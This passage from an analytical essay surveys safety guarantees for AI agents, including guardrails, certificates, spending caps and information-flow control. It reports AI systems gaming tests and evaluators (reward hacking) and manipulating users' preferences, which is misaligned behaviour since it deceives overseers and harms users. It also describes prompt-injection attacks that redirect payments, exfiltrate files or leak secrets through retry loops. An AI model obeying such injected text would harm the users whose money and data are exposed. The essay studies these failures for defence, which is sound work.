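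The shopping test provides much weaker evidence because it had only eight carts. ReGuard met the budget in 87.5% of cases, the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama models met it in 50% to 62.5%. ReGuard's lead over the best Llama models is therefore only two carts.

### Advising a driver

In the third test, the AI could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise picked a different option.

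ReGuard spoke to the driver when its monitor classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. This cut the ordinary driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% and raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 44.9% to 64.2%. For the driver who wanted urgency, the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

ReGuard's prompt made the task easier by including the correct steering action and, for the second driver, the rule about urgency. The test therefore measured whether ReGuard could phrase advice persuasively, not whether it could work out what was safe or how the driver would react. When advising the ordinary driver at every step with the same hints, an untrained copy of the model reached the goal in 82.4% of runs, compared with 84.9% for ReGuard. Both did better than ReGuard did when it gave advice only after an alarm, so the monitor probably raised too few alarms.

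In every test, the driver reacted as the prompt described, and those reactions stayed the same throughout. ReGuard intervened with the second driver in 72.4% of steps, or about three warnings every two seconds at two steps per second. The simulated driver has no memory of earlier warnings, but a real driver would probably start to ignore them.

### Where the implementation departs from the theorem

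In the 2024 game, the AI's policy has to work against the worst the person can do within the bound. ReGuard's value function maximises over the AI's policy but includes no opponent. The simulated driver is part of the environment, so the driver's policy becomes part of the transition model, as the pedestrian's did in the first section. A footnote refers to existing theory for a robust version, meant for an AI that is uncertain about the state of the world.

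| Premise of the theorem | ReGuard |
|---|---|
| The starting state passes the monitor | Developers can check this, but the monitor makes mistakes |
| The monitor judges the fallback policy correctly | In the driving test, it approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed |
| The person stays within a bound | There is no bound, only a fixed simulated driver |
| The model describes how the interaction evolves | ReGuard learned from simulators, which may differ from real use |

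The second row shows a measured violation. ReGuard correctly approved 99% of the actions from which it could recover but caught only 56% of those from which it could not. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that it overestimates its ability to recover.

Both papers' equations also average the value over what the AI might observe next, so safe outcomes can offset unsafe ones. Suppose a purchase has a 90% chance of leaving the user $20 under budget and a 10% chance of leaving them $50 over. The average margin is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = $13, so the purchase passes, although it breaks the budget one time in ten. The driving simulation had no such randomness.

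Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantees, and suggest adding a statistical one afterwards with methods such as conformal prediction. That guarantee could fail if users responded to the guardrail, as with the pedestrians and the car's radius.

ReGuard could in principle be trained against an adversary. *Turning Safety into Competence* trained its robots' filters against a learned adversary, and *MAGIC* (2026) trains a language model against an attacker that writes harmful prompts. An adversary for ReGuard would also need a bound on how a user may respond to advice over many steps. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses a different limitation of ReGuard, its fixed definition of failure, but its value function doesn't include an adversary either.

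### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often test agents on language models that play the user, which are poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as customers of the same airline and retail service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. They tended to give all the relevant information at once and seldom got angry. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

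*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

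Both studies measured customer service, not safety, and participants in the first were role-playing. Still, a guardrail that learns from cooperative simulated users may never encounter the reactions that matter most. Trautman and Patel found the same weakness in simulated crowds.

### Does predicting consequences help?

Other guardrails ask a language model to predict what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and found that such guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety policy they apply. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead tracks risk with a small neural network to reduce computation.

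In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements with four models. The agent received no predictions, received them as optional advice, or had to revise any action the predictions marked as unsafe. The table shows results for digital office tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: none | Completion: veto |
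|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The veto improved safety for all four models tested, while optional advice made two of them less safe. Running agents with the veto took about six times as much text processing as running them without predictions. In simulated household tasks, for three of the four models, the veto lowered the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe.

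Predictions also became less accurate further into the future, and a predictor could have high overall accuracy yet still miss dangers. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses every risky one. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so the gains may come partly from making the agent reconsider, regardless of what was predicted.

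### A certificate from ordinary logs

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, do offer a formal guarantee, for a much simpler description of the world:

1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. The answers form the state.
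2. Logs show how often each type of action leads to each next state.
3. The method adds a margin of error to every estimate. If an action has too little data, the method assumes the worst of its possible outcomes.
4. A program computes the highest probability of irreversible harm that any agent could cause, and forbids actions until this falls below a chosen limit.

The margins can be large. Suppose an action has one harmless and one harmful outcome, the model has 20 uncertain combinations of state and action, and none of the action's 10,000 logged uses caused harm. At 95% confidence, the method must still allow for a 1.8% chance of harm per use. The chance of harm over ten uses could then be about 17%, so a 5% limit would rule the action out.

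Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system, with six language-model agents and one scripted agent. In some runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and email them out. Without the filter, one 7-billion-parameter model caused harm in 31 of 39 such attacks. With it, none of the seven agents caused harm in 1,050 runs, so each agent's rate of harm is below 2% with 95% confidence. One agent's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the filter blocked a premature action and let it try again.

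The certificate holds for any agent behind the filter, including one hijacked by a hidden instruction, so developers can replace the language model without recalculating it. But the certificate assumes that stopping is always safe, which was false for the car and the shopping cart. It also assumes that the environment's response depends only on the recorded state and action, and Baheri and Wei explicitly exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity.

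A file system responds to a delete command in the same way whoever sends it, but people may not treat every request alike. In the simulation, the agent has a fixed 50% chance of obtaining confirmation each time it reads a file. If a manager gave the confirmation instead, they might start approving requests unread after seeing a hundred harmless ones. The filter would still record each change as confirmed, and the certificate would show the same low risk.

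## Why do fixed models fail for AI agents in open settings?

A file system can respond to a command in only a few ways, and an engineer can write them all down. An agent that sends messages, trades and runs code on the internet deals mostly with people and programs that the engineer has never heard of. A certificate for such an agent can still rest on a model of the world, but only if the model meets four premises:

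1. It includes everyone who can affect the outcome.
2. It bounds what each of them can do.
3. It can express the failure that the certificate rules out.
4. It stays accurate after the agent starts work.

### Who can reach the agent, and with what?

For a robot or a car, physical limits justify much of the first premise. Someone who moves at no more than 2 m/s can't touch a parked car within five seconds from more than 10 metres away, so the model can leave out everyone beyond that distance. On a network, distance doesn't limit who can affect an agent. Anyone who knows its address can email it, under as many names as they like, and someone who writes a web page can affect an agent that reads it a year later. Attackers exploit this through *prompt injection*, in which they place instructions in material the agent should only read, hoping it will obey them. In several incidents in 2026, agents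 interacted with each other and with outsiders even though their developers had assumed they were isolated.

A developer can let only known accounts write to the agent. That helps, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email without reading it closely.

The second premise is harder to meet. A pedestrian's legs limit their speed, but the only comparable limit on a message is its length. Bajcsy and Fisac allow the assumption that a person won't knowingly take harmful actions. This is reasonable for a child who wants help with popcorn, but not for a stranger who profits from the agent's mistakes.

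In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested how agents cope with such strangers by building a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wants up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer wants. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays.

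In one experiment, a business tried five kinds of manipulation in its description, including fake awards, alarming claims about competitors and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and prompt injections often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. Newer models may resist better, but the researchers wrote the tactics in advance, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

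If nobody can show which messages a model resists, a worst-case analysis has to assume that some message could make the model do anything its tools permit. Safety in that analysis then depends only on the tools, not on the model's judgement or on who writes to it.

### Which outcomes count as failure?

Bad advice and manipulation are harder to define than a collision. Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to tell an AI system what counts as failure: rules from its designers, common sense from its training data, explicit feedback from the user, and clues in the user's behaviour. The last two depend on a person the system may be influencing.

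Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a Markov decision process in which the person's preferences can change along with the state. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, the total is

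−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

and every further step adds another 100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. They also show that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good if the story around them changes, so the mathematics alone can't always determine which influence counts as a failure.

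This theoretical result uses small invented examples, so it doesn't show how often real assistants change people's preferences, but it does show how a certificate could be correct and still worthless. If "failure" means that the user ends up dissatisfied, a system can avoid failure by making the user easier to satisfy. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower definition of failure that doesn't depend on what the user comes to like, such as spending more than a fixed amount.

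### Does the model stay accurate?

An AI agent's behaviour can change even after a developer freezes its language model's weights, the numbers learned in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a model with fixed weights can adapt its outputs over time through feedback and through its context, the text it reads before responding. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues called one harmful form of this *in-context reward hacking*. For example, an agent trying to gain attention on social media can read its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, raising both engagement and toxicity.

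*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found a similar effect in essay writing. As a language model revised its essays in response to an automated evaluator, the evaluator's scores rose while scores from human readers fell. *COBALT* (2026) found that even the latest coding models, when given feedback from faulty tests, often changed their programs to satisfy those tests. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

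An agent with frozen weights has a fixed policy, in the first section's sense, if the state includes its whole context. A developer can read that context, whereas a car can't see a pedestrian's memory. But there are too many possible contexts to certify each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of different texts of 1,000 fragments has about 4,700 digits. A certificate therefore has to group these texts into a few categories, and the agent may act quite differently on two texts in the same category.

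The other agents can change too. In the Magentic market, customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, and even then it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A contractor that moved from third to first would make 4.5 times as many sales without lowering its price or improving its service. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could end up competing on speed instead of quality.

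No business in the simulation learned to do this, because the market was static. Suppose a developer measures such a market, finds that customers overpay by 5% on average, and certifies that they won't overpay by more than 10%. Once businesses discover that a fast reply matters more than a low price, the fastest can charge more. The overpayment could then exceed 10% even though the customers' agents haven't changed.

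Having more businesses to choose from didn't protect customers either. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Yet the strongest agents came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three best matches. The agents' performance depended heavily on the options the rest of the market presented to them.

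### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees, because testers can miss serious failures. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

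Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. Instead of predicting exactly what each person will do, the world model can allow each person a set of behaviours, and the verifier has to check every one. This set is an action bound, with the same trade-off between safety and usefulness as the bounds for pedestrians and drivers.

They also expect the world to change after deployment. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around automated cars. They suggest monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. A guarantee could also expire after a set period unless the developer verifies the system again. These measures help when the model fails gradually, but they may come too late when a single action does the damage, such as an agent publishing a customer's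 medical records.

Uncertainty about the model can go into the guarantee itself. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only a 37% guarantee. To reach 99%, ε would have to be about 0.001%. An estimate of ε from ordinary use may also be far too low once attackers start looking for situations that the model gets wrong.

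Critics object that the world is too complex to model this well. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that the models and measurements needed for strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general objection. They argued that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. An AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must also be able to predict the world well, which suggests sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

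The third reply is persuasive. An explicit bound on other people's actions gives a regulator something to dispute, which a test report often doesn't. The second reply is weaker. A guarantee has to cover every response that could occur, while a dangerous plan only has to work against the ones that do. An agent can also do serious harm without predicting anything well, for instance by sending money to the wrong person. The problem with the first reply is that a model with realistic uncertainty about everyone on the internet might produce a guarantee too weak to use.

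The proposal is much stronger in narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These guarantees hardly depend on how people respond. But if a thief tricks an employee into revealing a password, the login guarantee still holds while protecting less than the computer's owner expected.

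Recent guarantees for language-model agents are also narrow. Baheri and Wei's 2026 certificate covers a simulated file system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a theorem about how data can move through an agent's program. Neither result includes a model of how people respond to the agent.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A developer who can't bound other people's actions can still bound the agent's. Suppose a payment service refuses any payment that would take an agent's spending above $200 in a day. Over 30 days, the agent can spend at most

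30 × 200 = $6,000

whoever persuades it and however they do it. The proof needs no model of sellers or attackers, or even of the agent's reasoning. It does require the payment service to be outside the agent's control and to count every payment. If the agent can start ten copies of itself and each has its own cap, together they can spend $60,000. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can spend $400 within two minutes.

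The cap covers only direct spending. An agent could use $200 as the deposit on a contract that commits its owner to pay far more. The cap also doesn't stop the agent from leaking data or harming third parties, for example by publishing a false accusation.

A *permission* determines whether the agent can use a tool. An agent without access to email can't leak data by email, but most useful agents need some way to send information out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a developer permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. To prevent this without banning email, the developer has to control which data can go into which message.

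*Information-flow control* does that by attaching a label to each piece of data. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses such labels to defend agents against prompt injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
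3. When the plan needs information from an email or a web page, a second language model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel may be able to change the address that the second model extracts. But the attacker can't add a step that emails the user's files, because the first model has already written the plan and never reads the channel. If the policy requires a trusted address, it will block messages to both the false address and Bob's real one, because both came from the channel.

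### What these limits cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with newer models. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which uses stricter tracking. Randori's plan can *endorse* a particular piece of untrusted data, or declare in advance that the agent may act on it. The table adds up their results across language models, but the rows don't all use the same models, and the last column counts only completed runs.

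| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 103 of 144 | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori without endorsement | 56 of 96 | 0 of 864 |

Switching on CaMeL's policy checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error for each model is more than 20 percentage points, and the true drop could be considerably smaller or larger. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

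The policy checks stopped few additional attacks in this test because the separation between the two models had already stopped nearly all attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. Still, five successes in 622 runs is not negligible if an attacker can find out which attacks work and repeat them against thousands of users.

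The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a leak when a secret determines whether the program changes a variable. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens, although an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. The loop that retries failed plans, which runs outside the tracking, can also leak secrets. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and the loop can repeat this many times. Twenty such facts are enough to identify a bank balance of up to about a million dollars. Randori avoids this by testing plans on artificial data until one works, and only then using the real account.

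Garby and colleagues prove that a plan without endorsements can't break the policy, even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote the plan. The developer still has to label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. This turns the earlier worst-case analysis, in which only the tools matter, into a usable guarantee.

Endorsement weakens the guarantee because some tasks require the agent to trust what it reads. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The genuine and fake requests would both be labeled as coming from an untrusted file, so the agent can't use the labels to tell them apart. Without endorsement, the agent blocks both the attack and the genuine payment.

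CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. Their program converts the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could run, then tests rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval" or "close every incident ticket that you open". If a sequence of steps breaks a rule, the program returns that sequence, which the language model can use to repair the plan. The check treats every loop as if it could stop or continue after any round, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Like Baheri and Wei's filter, it can't detect whether the person who gives approval reads the request.

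An agent also needs to answer its user, and these limits don't cover how its answers affect that person. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist could have done so without breaking any spending cap or rule about private data, because showing him another article costs no money and reveals nothing private.
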